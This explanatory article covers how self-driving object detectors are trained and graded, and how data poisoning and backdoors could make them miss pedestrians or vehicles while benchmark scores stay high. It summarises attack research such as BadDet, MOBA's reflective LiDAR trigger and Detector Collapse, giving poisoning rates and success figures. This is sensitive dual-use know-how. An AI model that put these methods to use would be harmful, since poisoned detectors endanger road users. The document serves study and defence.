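# Poisoned training data in self-driving object detection, and why benchmark scores can miss rare-case failures

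## How does a car's object detector learn, and how is it graded?

Self-driving cars locate other road users with an object detector, a machine-learning model that finds objects in an image or a laser scan. For each object, the detector outputs a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Engineers train it on large collections of recordings in which people have marked the cars and pedestrians by hand. Anyone who can change the recordings or the marks can therefore change what the detector does. Researchers call such deliberate corruption data poisoning. A poisoned detector may work normally almost everywhere and fail only under particular conditions, such as when a certain object is in view, and the usual tests may contain few such cases or none.

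### One pedestrian, from recording to braking

*Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of building a self-driving car's software. In an end-to-end design, one model or group of models turns sensor data into a driving decision. In a modular design, separate components handle sensing, perception, decisions and vehicle control, and the object detector is part of perception. The modular design makes it possible to trace how each component handles a single person.

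Suppose a woman steps off a kerb in front of a test car that is collecting data. The car's cameras record her colours and outline. Its LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, records her as part of a point cloud, the set of 3D points that the sensor returns. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) lists low light, rain, fog and glare as problems for cameras, and fog and distance as problems for LiDAR. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the driving dataset of that name, found up to 12,000 LiDAR points on a labelled object 3 metres away and up to 100 on one at 80 metres. Radar works better in bad weather, but its data is too coarse to show a person's shape.

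An annotator then labels the woman with a box and a class. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the Waymo Open Dataset, describes what a label contains. In the point cloud it has seven numbers: three for the centre of the box, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction the object faces. In the camera image it has four. Waymo's annotators labelled the laser scans and the images separately, and gave each object an identifier that stays the same from frame to frame. Trained staff drew all the boxes and then reviewed them. But the training software receives the label as a short row of numbers and a word, and has no other information about where the woman stood.

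During training, the software feeds a recording to the model, compares the model's boxes with the labels, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this across the dataset many times. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that standard loss functions weight every example equally. Safety engineers, by contrast, usually treat risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare event with terrible consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one. Developers have to account for severity deliberately, for which they can add weights to the loss or repeat the important examples.

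On the road there are no labels. The trained detector receives a new frame, and if all goes well it outputs a box around the next pedestrian with a high confidence score. A tracker then links detections across frames, so that the car has a person with a position and a speed instead of a series of unrelated boxes. The baseline tracker that Sun and colleagues built shows how much a missed detection costs. It discards detections with a score under 0.2. When a detection matches an existing track, the tracker adds the detection's score to the track's own score, up to a ceiling of 3, and it subtracts 0.3 for every frame without a match. At Waymo's ten frames a second, a well-established track would therefore need a full second of unbroken misses to run down to zero. A lapse of one or two frames does little harm. A detector that misses the same woman in every frame is another matter, because the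 tracker never gets a detection from which to start a track. (This is a research baseline; a production car may have other sensors and other models to fall back on.)

The decision component plans a path around the tracked objects, and the control component brakes or steers. Abrecht and colleagues describe a case where someone places a disruptive patch in the scene, the detector misses a stop sign, and the car may drive through the junction. They also describe a harmless error, where the model mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different sign that also requires stopping, so the car stops anyway. The danger of a detection error depends on what the car does next, but the standard scores measure only the detection.

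### Three public datasets

Three public datasets recur in research on driving detectors. The oldest is KITTI, which Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun presented in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* in 2012. They drove a station wagon with two colour cameras, two greyscale cameras and a laser scanner around Karlsruhe, and annotators drew 3D boxes around cars, vans, trucks, trams, pedestrians and cyclists. The benchmark's page, *Object Detection Evaluation*, lists 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, each with its point cloud. KITTI has no night or rain recordings, but it is still in use. After a server restoration in September 2026, researchers were asked on the KITTI website to resubmit recent results.

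Caesar and colleagues recorded nuScenes in Boston and Singapore, using cars that each carried six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. The dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Annotators labelled two frames per second, producing 1.4 million 3D boxes in 23 classes, ten of which count in the detection benchmark.

The first published version of the Waymo Open Dataset contains 1,150 scenes, each 20 seconds long, recorded in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View with five cameras and five LiDAR sensors. About 12 million labeled boxes in the LiDAR data mark vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

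All three set aside part of the data for testing. The labels there serve as the answer key.

### When does a box count as correct?

A predicted box almost never matches the labeled box exactly, so a benchmark needs a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

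Suppose the label puts the woman in a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector outputs a box of the same size, 8 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 32 × 100 = 3,200 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800 pixels. The IoU is 3,200 ÷ 4,800, or about 0.67.

Whether 0.67 is good enough depends on the threshold. Sun and colleagues require 0.5 for pedestrians and 0.7 for vehicles, so this box counts as a correct detection for a pedestrian, but the same overlap on a car would be an error. The same division works for 3D boxes, using volumes instead of areas.

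The same shift in position lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. In their baseline laser detector, Sun and colleagues used template boxes 0.9 metres long for pedestrians and 4.73 metres long for vehicles. Shifting each box 30 centimetres along its length reduces its IoU with the original box to 0.5 for the pedestrian and 0.88 for the vehicle. Caesar and colleagues gave this sensitivity as one reason for dropping IoU from the nuScenes benchmark. In nuScenes, a prediction matches a label if their centres lie within a set distance of each other on the ground, whatever the size of the predicted box.

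### From single boxes to average precision

*A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) gives the usual formulas for precision and recall, two ratios that summarise a detector's hits and errors. Precision is the number of correct boxes divided by the number of boxes the detector output. Recall is the number of correct boxes divided by the number of labelled objects. A detector that outputs one correct box for a crowded street has perfect precision but very low recall. Covering the image with boxes may find every object, but most of the boxes would be wrong. Average precision (AP) combines the two ratios across the whole range of confidence scores.

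If a detector outputs six boxes on a test set with five labelled pedestrians, the grading software sorts the boxes by confidence, then checks whether each one matches a labelled pedestrian at the chosen IoU threshold. Each label can match only one box. Geiger and colleagues, for example, count a second detection of the same object as a false alarm. The software recalculates precision and recall after each box.

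| Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | hit | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 0.90 | hit | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 0.70 | false alarm | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 0.60 | hit | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 0.40 | false alarm | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 0.30 | hit | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Plotted against recall, precision zigzags downwards. To smooth the curve, the software assigns to each level of recall *r* the best precision the detector reached at that recall or any higher one. AP is the area under the result. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, who multiply by 100:

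$$AP = 100 \int_0^1 \max\{p(r') \mid r' \geq r\}\, dr$$

For the six boxes, precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to 0.6, then 0.67 up to 0.8. The detector never found the fifth pedestrian, so the range from 0.8 to 1.0 adds nothing. The area is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.68.

Benchmarks calculate AP differently. COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs, samples the precision-recall curve at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall, as *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) explains. This method would give the example an AP of 0.69. nuScenes discards the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. These differences hardly matter for judging a single detector, but they do matter when comparing AP scores from different benchmarks.

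Detections that a car might never use can also raise AP. In the example, detecting the fourth pedestrian raises the score even though the detector's confidence was only 0.30. A car whose software ignored detections with confidence below 0.5 would brake for only three of the five people.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. If a detector has an AP of 0.80 for cars, 0.68 for pedestrians and 0.50 for cyclists, its mAP is 0.66. Cars are far more common than cyclists in traffic, but the two classes carry the same weight in the mean. Within a class, common cases do carry more weight than rare ones, because every labelled pedestrian counts once, whether she is on a distant pavement or directly in the car's path.

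Many papers also average over IoU thresholds. *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) describes the COCO convention, written as AP@[.5:.95] or mAP 0.5:0.95, which is the mean of AP at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The pedestrian box with an IoU of 0.67 counts as a hit at the first four thresholds. At the other six, it counts as both a false alarm and a missed pedestrian. A detector therefore needs tighter boxes to score well on this average than on AP at 0.5 alone. COCO's terminology can confuse readers, because "AP" there often means the average over all classes. The nuScenes score also averages over four thresholds, but these are distances between centres of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

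None of these versions measures everything a car needs to know. For example, AP doesn't account for heading, the direction a road user is facing, so Sun and colleagues added a variant that does. Their baseline laser detector scored 62.1 for pedestrians on ordinary AP and 50.2 on the variant.

### Poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples and honest mistakes

Poisoning means deliberately altering recordings or labels, before or during training, so that a model trained on them will behave differently. This could happen at several points between the test car and the finished model. The aim may be as crude as making the detector worse at finding cyclists.

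Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model learns from the corrupted data and shows only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be an object, a pattern or a condition. A backdoored detector might miss pedestrians who carry a red umbrella but find other pedestrians as reliably as any other model.

An attacker can create an adversarial example without access to the training data. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input at test time, using a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has. The patch near the stop sign in Abrecht and colleagues' example is an adversarial example. An adversarial patch and a backdoor trigger could look identical, since both might be a sticker on a sign. One way to tell them apart is to show the sticker to a second detector trained on clean data. A backdoor trigger should have no special effect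 on that detector, because the first detector learned the association from poisoned data. An adversarial patch might fool the second detector too, though its effect often depends on the particular model.

An honest labelling mistake is a wrong box or class that nobody intended. For example, an annotator may overlook a pedestrian behind a van or draw the box too small. An attacker can produce the same missing box on purpose, and the dataset does not record intent. The pattern across many labels may help distinguish the two. Careless errors should be fairly scattered, while an attacker planting a backdoor needs the altered examples to share the trigger. But honest errors can also follow a pattern. If annotators regularly overlook people in dark clothing at night, a detector trained on those labels may learn to miss the same people without any attack.

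An average score can hide weak performance in some conditions, even in a detector that nobody has tampered with. The baseline that Sun and colleagues reported scored 62.1 for pedestrians overall, but 71.3 for people within 30 metres and 47.0 for people beyond 50. The Waymo benchmark reports scores separately by distance. It doesn't do so for other, rarer conditions, and only 79 of Waymo's 798 training scenes took place at night. How can a detector score well on a benchmark and still fail dangerously in one particular situation, and what would it take to notice?

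## Who could corrupt driving data, and at what point?

Many people handle a recording between the test car and the finished detector. Someone drives the car, someone uploads the data and picks frames from it, and contractors or software add the labels. The developer may then mix in a public dataset or start from a model that another team trained. What a dishonest person could change depends on which of these steps they have access to. Someone who can leave an object beside the road, for example, can rarely open the label files. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish physical access to the scene or the sensors, remote access to data in transit, and privileged access to stored files and software. They don't assume that any one attacker has all three.

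### Before anyone draws a box

An attacker can influence what a data-collection vehicle records without touching a computer. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes an attacker who puts a small object on some of the cars that the vehicle might pass. The LiDAR records the object along with the car, and an annotator who later labels the car as a car is correct. The attacker can't be sure that these recordings will end up in the training data, because the developer decides which streets to drive and which frames to keep.

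Outsiders have more opportunity to corrupt the data if the developer also collects recordings from customers. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that some car owners supply point clouds and draw the bounding boxes themselves. An owner who had recorded the woman stepping off the kerb could add points to the scan before uploading it, or leave her out of the labels.

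An attacker might intercept the data during upload. Once it is in storage, anyone with privileged access could change the recordings, the labels or both. Gupta and Passerone also describe how outsiders steal driving data through phishing, malware or badly protected storage. A thief who can write to the storage as well as read it could also poison the data. Ordinary security measures, such as access rights, logs and encrypted transfers, help protect against these attacks. Developers can also compute a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, but it can't detect changes made before they computed it.

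Someone then has to choose which frames to label, and can do damage at this stage just by deleting some. If an engineer drops most of the frames showing pedestrians at night, the detector will learn little about people in the dark, even if every remaining label is correct. A team can check for this by comparing the chosen frames with a plan for how much night and rain the dataset should contain. Several of the experts interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) said that such planning was lacking, and one research engineer remarked that most datasets capture sunny conditions. A saboteur could also use privacy rules as a plausible excuse for removing pictures of people. According to the study, confusion about those rules already leads teams to leave out sensitive samples.

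Saeeda and colleagues provide the best available study of how the industry labels its data. They interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK between October 2024 and April 2025, and sorted the recurring problems into 18 types of error. None of these involves an attacker, but they show where labeling checks are weak.

### Contractors and their instructions

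Saeeda and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a carmaker's requirements may pass through several suppliers before reaching the annotators who draw bounding boxes. An annotator could delete a pedestrian's bounding box, shrink it or give it the wrong class. But each annotator labels only a small share of a large dataset, and a colleague may review the work or label the same frames again for comparison.

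A supervisor or the author of the instructions has much more influence. One interviewee argued that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages of guidelines, and another said the instructions were often incomplete or altered by the time they arrived. Several found it unclear which pedestrians counted as "relevant". If someone added a rule to skip pedestrians with umbrellas covering their faces, citing privacy, honest annotators would follow it. Their labels would agree, so comparing different annotators' boxes would not reveal the problem.

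Annotators can also mislabel a subset of the data by accident. A perception expert at an annotation company gave the example of red cars being systematically mislabelled, perhaps because supervisors had interpreted the rules differently.

### How a LiDAR label ends up in a camera image

Drawing boxes separately for each sensor, as Waymo's annotators did, is expensive. A team can instead label each object once, in the LiDAR point cloud, and have software compute the matching box in the camera image.

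For a pedestrian, the software first finds the eight corners of her 3D box. It converts each corner *p* from the LiDAR's coordinates to the camera's, using a rotation *R* and a shift *t* that describe how the two sensors are mounted relative to each other:

$$(x, y, z) = R\,p + t$$

Here *z* is the distance ahead of the camera, and *x* and *y* are the distances to the side and downwards. The software then computes the corner's position in the image, in pixels:

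$$u = f\,\frac{x}{z} + c_u, \qquad v = f\,\frac{y}{z} + c_v$$

The number *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, and $c_u$ and $c_v$ mark the centre of the image. The smallest rectangle around the eight resulting points becomes the image label.

Engineers obtain *R* and *t* by calibrating the sensors, and a calibration mistake moves every label that depends on these values. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025), a study of how to detect such mistakes, treats rotation errors of 0.5 to 5 degrees and position errors of 4 to 10 centimetres as miscalibration.

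Even the smallest of those rotations, turning the LiDAR's coordinates sideways by 0.5 degrees, moves labels near the middle of the image by about 9 pixels at any distance if the focal length is 1,000 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers 50 pixels at 10 metres, so the shifted label still has an IoU of about 0.70 with the correct one. At 50 metres she covers only 10 pixels, and the IoU falls to 0.07. A sideways position error of 10 centimetres is a fifth of her width at any distance, so the IoU stays at 0.67. Somebody who checks the calibration by looking at nearby people could therefore approve a rotation error that has ruined the labels of distant ones.

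Timing causes a different error. A rotating LiDAR typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, but the dataset records all boxes as if they belonged to a single instant. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres during one scan (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026, *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*). If the annotator fits the box to the laser points, the box marks where the car was when the laser hit it, which may be before or after the recorded time.

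Justo Miro and colleagues found boxes misplaced by timing errors in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a dataset of their own. In one Argoverse 2 example, the box matched laser points captured 30 milliseconds away from its official time. An object moving at 30 metres per second travels 0.9 metres in that time. For Waymo's 4.73-metre vehicle template, a shift of that size along its length reduces the IoU to 0.68, just under the benchmark's threshold of 0.7. To correct the boxes, they estimated each object's speed, turning rate and acceleration from several frames, then moved the laser points to where they would have been at the official time. Some of the original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors were largest for fast-moving objects and would be zero for parked cars.

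These mistakes are hard to see because the wrong box fits the laser points in its frame. A corrected box may look worse, since the points no longer seem to lie inside it. A reviewer who checks one frame at a time could easily approve the wrong box.

Someone could also cause such errors on purpose. Gupta and Passerone list calibration data among an attacker's possible targets, and a person who edited a calibration file or a clock offset could shift thousands of labels without editing any of them directly. This attack would be imprecise if it affected every scene, but it might pass for an accident. Engineers can catch it by drawing the computed boxes over the camera images and comparing the sensors' timestamps. Some interviewees said timestamp checks and calibration records were missing. One had compared computed boxes with the images and found that the boxes sometimes missed the object.

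Other automatic labels come from a model that proposes boxes for annotators to accept or correct. If someone tampers with that model, or if it has never learned to recognise a rare vehicle, the same mistake can appear throughout the dataset. Annotators are supposed to catch it, but a researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that people trusted the tools too much and "rubber-stamped" labels.

### How much do wrong labels hurt a detector?

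The measured damage depends heavily on the kind of error. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) reports an experiment on KITTI where only a tenth of the data had labels. The researchers randomly gave 20% of the labelled objects a new class, which left about 87% of the class labels correct. They then repaired many of the errors automatically, using predictions that stayed the same when they altered the images, and raised the share of correct labels to 95.7%. The detector trained on the repaired labels scored an mAP of 42.55, against 47.16 with the original labels. A drop of more than four points is large for roughly 4% wrong labels, although each labelled object probably mattered more than it would in a full dataset because there were so few.

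*Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) found that mAP fell by less than two points when 60% of labels were missing, but by nearly half when 30% of boxes were inaccurate. The objects in these aerial photographs were so small that a shift of a few pixels can eliminate the overlap between a box and its object. The second result may therefore exaggerate what would happen to a nearby car, but it is a better guide to distant pedestrians.

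Deleting labels could do more harm if the deletions were concentrated on one kind of object. In the first result the omissions were random, so the detector still saw plenty of correctly labelled examples of every kind. If the same number of missing boxes all belonged to pedestrians with umbrellas, few correct examples would be left to outweigh them. Timing errors are also concentrated, because they mostly affect fast vehicles, and they may push all those vehicles' boxes in the same direction. A detector can learn a consistent shift much as it learns anything else in the labels.

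The usual methods for handling bad labels also assume that many labels are reliable, and use those to correct or discount the rest. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) deals with a case where that assumption fails. Its drones carry two kinds of camera, one of them thermal. When the two views don't line up, every box carried over from one to the other is wrong, so there are no reliable labels to compare with.

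Calibration errors also matter after training, when the car is on the road. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) illustrates how a misaligned LiDAR can place a vehicle 100 metres ahead in the wrong lane, since an error of one degree moves it about 1.7 metres sideways at that distance. In the paper's tests of four detectors from the nuScenes leaderboard, scores dropped clearly when the LiDAR was misaligned, but hardly at all when the camera was misaligned by the same angle. In *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a model matched misplaced laser points with the wrong part of the image and became less accurate, but training on deliberately misaligned data made it more robust. Developers know what errors they introduce for this purpose, unlike errors that go unnoticed in the training labels.

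Label errors can also distort comparisons between detectors. Justo Miro and colleagues found that the timing errors changed benchmark results by more than the usual improvement from one leading method to the next.

### Public datasets and ready-made models

Anyone who controls the files of a public dataset can change both recordings and labels, and the changes reach everyone who downloads it. Years may pass before anyone inspects the data carefully, even though thousands of users could. VentureBeat's *Roboflow* (2020) describes how Brad Dwyer, founder of the software company Roboflow, examined 15,000 driving images released by the online school Udacity. An outside firm had labelled them using both software and people. Roughly 5,000 images lacked labels for some of the vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists in them. Others had duplicate boxes or boxes around nothing.

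Thousands of students were using the dataset, some of them with an open-source self-driving project. Nobody has suggested that the omissions were deliberate, but a few hundred deliberate ones would have been very hard to recognise among so many accidental ones.

A developer who downloads a trained model may be unable to inspect its training data. El Periódico's *Un “punto ciego” de la IA podría permitir a ciberdelincuentes secuestrar vehículos* (2026) covers VillainNet, an attack that researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated on supernets, which are large networks containing many smaller ones. The car switches between the smaller networks as conditions change. The researchers poisoned the training so that the backdoor affected only one of them. The backdoor stayed inactive until the car selected that network, for example in rain, and then worked in nearly 99% of cases.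 The newspaper reports that finding such a backdoor could make a safety audit up to 66 times as expensive. A developer who tests only a few of the smaller networks may never run the poisoned one.

Zhang and colleagues also note that developers sometimes rent computing services to train their models, so a dishonest employee of the provider could alter the dataset there. By then, the developer's labels may have passed every review.

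### Can an outsider really edit the labels?

Researchers disagree about which of these attackers deserve attention. Parsons and Li call altered-label attacks unrealistic. They argue that reviewers of crowd-sourced or third-party labels look for the mismatches between object and label that such attacks produce, and that companies that record and label their own data control the process tightly. They conclude that a realistic attacker can change only the scenes, as their own attack does. They tested it by adding points to existing KITTI scans and leave open whether a physical object would work as well. Zhang and colleagues see many more opportunities for attack, because developers use public datasets, accept data from car owners and pay others to train models.

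The interviews are hard to reconcile with Parsons and Li's confidence in reviewers. One interviewee said that, with so much data, "manual review is not economically viable". Another described annotation companies that aimed for 95% accuracy and checked it by hand, without automated tests. A batch of 100,000 boxes can meet that target with 5,000 wrong ones, even if those 5,000 share a pattern. Keeping the work in-house does not guarantee control either. A machine-learning expert at a carmaker warned that internal teams may explain the labelling rules in meetings and never write them down. It would then be hard to tell later whether a strange label broke the rules.

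Zhang and colleagues' version also has a weakness. The companies in the interview study exchange data and labels through contracts, and the study doesn't describe car owners who upload their own bounding boxes. Twenty experts from Europe and the UK can't represent the whole industry, but their accounts make the customer with a doctored label file look like the least typical attacker. An employee of a labelling contractor, or someone who has broken into the contractor's systems, is more plausible.

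Parsons and Li are probably right about a stranger who has access only to the street. Their conclusion doesn't extend to people inside the supply chain, whom the reviews described in the interviews could easily miss. It also fits poorly with part of their own scenario, in which the attacker might compromise the distribution of a third-party dataset, because that attacker could normally access the labels as well as the scans. Unlike an altered-label attack, though, a clean-label attack would survive even a perfect label review.

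### No known attack on a driving dataset

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) reports no known poisoning incident involving self-driving cars, either in the media or in earlier research. It rates threats on four levels, from attacks on tasks unrelated to vehicles up to vulnerabilities that have affected a car on the road. Most of the poisoning attacks in its overview are at the second level, where researchers attack a driving-related task such as recognising traffic signs. One attack, against lane detection, reached the third level because the researchers tried it on a small test vehicle. No confirmed case involving driving data appears to have come to light since, as VillainNet was a laboratory demonstration.

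People have tried to poison other kinds of training data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* mentions the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make chatbots repeat propaganda. Some chatbots later cited its sites. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes people who openly discuss publishing corrupted material for future models to train on. But these people only have to put material on the web. To reach a carmaker's training data, they would need to get an object in front of its test cars or get into its supply chain, then wait for the company to train and deploy a new model.

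The lack of known cases is some evidence that crude attacks are not frequent. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that poisoning that clearly harms a model's performance is unlikely to reach production, because the developer would notice. They also report that conventional security flaws seem more common in practice than attacks on AI, and a criminal with an easier way into a car has little reason to work for months on poisoning its training data.

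Backdoors are much harder to rule out, because the developer doesn't know what trigger to look for. Even if a backdoored detector caused a crash, investigators would see a missed pedestrian, which also happens with detectors trained on clean data. To identify the backdoor, they would have to trace the failure to particular training examples and then show that someone had altered them on purpose. The interviews suggest that the records needed to do so are often incomplete.

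## What can a planted trigger make a detector do?

An attacker plants a backdoor by supplying training examples that teach a detector an exception along with its ordinary task. The training software can't distinguish these examples from the rest, so they count towards the loss like any others.

Suppose a dataset contains 50,000 correctly labelled pedestrians. An attacker edits pictures of 100 more so that they carry red umbrellas, and deletes their boxes. If ℓ is the loss on one example, training has to reduce the sum

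$$L = \sum_{\text{clean}} \ell \; + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell$$

A detector that ignores umbrellas will put boxes around those 100 people, and each box adds to the second sum. Detecting fewer pedestrians in general would lower the second sum but raise the first much more. The detector gets the lowest total by treating a red umbrella as a sign that there is no pedestrian. This lowers the second sum and hardly affects the first, because almost nobody in the clean pictures has a red umbrella. For the same reason, it hardly affects the score on an ordinary test set.

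The exception weakens if the trigger also appears with correct labels. The usual loss for classification is lowest when the model's confidence matches the frequency in the training data. If five other people in the dataset carry red umbrellas and have boxes, a detector that treats all umbrella carriers alike should report such a person with a confidence of about 5/105, or 0.05. With 400 such people, the confidence rises to 400/500, or 0.80, and the backdoor fails. An attacker will therefore look for a trigger that is rare in the dataset, such as an odd object or unusual weather. The altered examples can then be a tiny share of the dataset, here 0.2%, although a real detector may need more than a handful to learn the exception.

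### BadDet's four outcomes

Most early backdoor research studied models that assign one class to a whole image. A detector can go wrong in more ways because it also has to decide how many objects there are and where they are. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) tried to cause four of these failures. They pasted a small chessboard pattern onto everyday photographs from two public collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO, changed the labels to match the outcome they wanted, and trained two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, on the altered data.

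| Outcome | Change to the labels | Share of images altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | Add a "person" box around the pattern | 10% | 95–98% |
| Vanished object | Delete the box of a person with the pattern | 20% | 55–80% |
| One object misclassified | Change the class of an object with the pattern to "person" | 30% | 59–88% |
| All objects misclassified | Change every class in the image to "person" | 30% | 47–76% |

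The ranges cover both detectors and both datasets. Making a detector report a person who wasn't there was easiest, probably because the detector only has to recognise the trigger. To make the detector miss a real person, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture that looks like a person. To change the class of every object, a trigger in the corner has to affect objects far from it.

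Chan and colleagues reported that poisoning reduced detectors' performance on normal images by less than 10%. They also tested clean detectors on images containing the pattern, and these missed fewer than 5% of the marked people. The poisoned detectors had therefore learned to ignore people who carried the pattern, and were not missing them just because it covered them up.

One of their results shows that the overall score can stay nearly normal even when the test set is full of triggers. When they marked every person in the PASCAL VOC test images with the trigger, average precision for people fell from 76.6 to 27.1 on the poisoned Faster R-CNN, but mAP fell only from 76.7 to 74.5. The dataset has 20 classes, so a drop of 49.5 points in one of them lowers the mean by about 2.5.

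Further training on clean data weakened some backdoors more than others. Chan and colleagues poisoned detectors on COCO, then trained them further on clean PASCAL VOC images, much as a developer might adapt a downloaded model. The trigger still made the detectors report a nonexistent person in more than 92% of cases and miss 51–63% of real people. Misclassification fell to 14–18%. They suggest it fell because the two datasets define some classes differently, so the detectors had to relearn what those objects look like.

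All of these triggers were digital. (The same paper proposes a defence, Detector Cleanse, which looks for triggers while the detector is running.)

### Physical triggers for LiDAR

In the same year, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to LiDAR in the attack that relied on data from car owners. Their trigger was an object, such as a large ball on a vehicle's roof. They added it to a small fraction of the training scans and altered the labels of the vehicles carrying it, so that the detector learned to miss those vehicles. Parsons and Li, who review the attack, say that it also worked with physical objects and that clean mAP stayed high.

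A large ball on a car roof is easy to spot, but a smaller object reflects fewer laser pulses, so the detector may not pick it up from every angle and distance. In *MOBA* (2026), Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues tried to solve this with a reflective coating. LiDAR records each point's position and how strongly it reflects the laser, so a small surface can stand out if it is reflective enough.

The attacker edits the training scans on a computer but later uses a real object, so the simulated trigger and the real one have to look alike to the detector. This is difficult because brightness depends on the angle at which the laser hits a surface. Chaturvedi and colleagues took a standard physical model of how rough surfaces scatter light and averaged it over the possible angles to get one realistic brightness value for the simulated trigger. They adjusted the trigger's size for distance, added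 it to existing scans, and altered the labels so that the detector learned to output a shrunken box for the marked vehicle, or no box at all. A shrunken box leaves the vehicle on the car's list of objects, but with the wrong size and perhaps the wrong distance.

The researchers then tested the attack on LiDAR and camera recordings they had made outdoors. They report a success rate of 93.50%, which they say beats earlier physical attacks by more than 41% on average. The attack also worked on detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data. The attacker has to know the laser's wavelength, but manufacturers often publish it. The altered labels may be a bigger obstacle, since anyone who compared the boxes with the scans would see that some don't cover their vehicles.

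### Attackers who control the training

Some of the most damaging camera attacks need more than a corrupted dataset. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) built detectors that fail across the whole image when a trigger appears anywhere in it. One version, Sponge, outputs a flood of false boxes, and the other, Blinding, finds almost nothing. They put the trigger into 10% of the training data and left the labels unchanged, but also changed the training software to add a second loss that rewarded failure on triggered images. A company that trains models for others or anyone who publishes ready-made models could do this, but a dishonest annotator couldn't.

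On COCO, a clean Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 37.4 on normal images and 33.2 on images with the trigger, so the trigger lowered accuracy somewhat even without poisoned training data. The Sponge detector scored 35.8 on normal images and 0.4 with the trigger, and the Blinding detector scored 36.0 and 6.6. A developer who tested either one only on normal images would see a drop of less than two points from the clean detector's score.

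Sponge also slows a detector, because the software has to compare overlapping boxes and throw out the duplicates. On one graphics card, a YOLOv5 detector took 114 milliseconds to process a triggered image, while a clean detector took about 5 milliseconds to process a poisoned image. A car that processes ten frames a second has 100 milliseconds for each.

For a physical test, the researchers filmed triggers from different angles and at distances of 1 to 5 metres. A detector that had learned one fixed picture of a basketball reacted to it in 48% of frames on average as the angle changed, and in 38% as the distance changed. When they used an image generator to vary the basketballs in the training pictures and tested with a real ball, the averages rose to 76% and 75%. But a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour covers 5 metres in 0.6 seconds, so the test gives little evidence about whether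 the ball would work from far enough away to affect braking.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found that earlier attacks were weaker than their success rates suggested. BadDet's misclassification attack counts as a success when the detector gives a marked object the wrong class, but a detector can also output a second box for the same object with the correct class. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on COCO with three detectors, the wrong class appeared for more than 99% of marked objects, but the correct class also appeared for 45–76% of them. A car that receives both boxes has still detected the object, though how it responds depends on the rest of its software.

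Altering the training data alone did not reliably make objects vanish. One version of the attack deleted the boxes of objects marked with the trigger, as in BadDet, but for every class. At test time, the trigger hid 35% of objects from FCOS, 40% from Faster R-CNN and 97% from DINO, a more recent design. An outsider who poisons a dataset usually won't know which kind of detector the developer will train on it.

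The BadDet+ attack adds a penalty during training whenever the detector confidently recognises the true class of an object marked with the trigger. With triggers in half of the training images, all three detectors tested missed about 97–98% of marked objects. On clean images, mAP fell by about one point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but from 50.4 to 44.4 for DINO. Like Detector Collapse, BadDet+ requires the attacker to control the training process.

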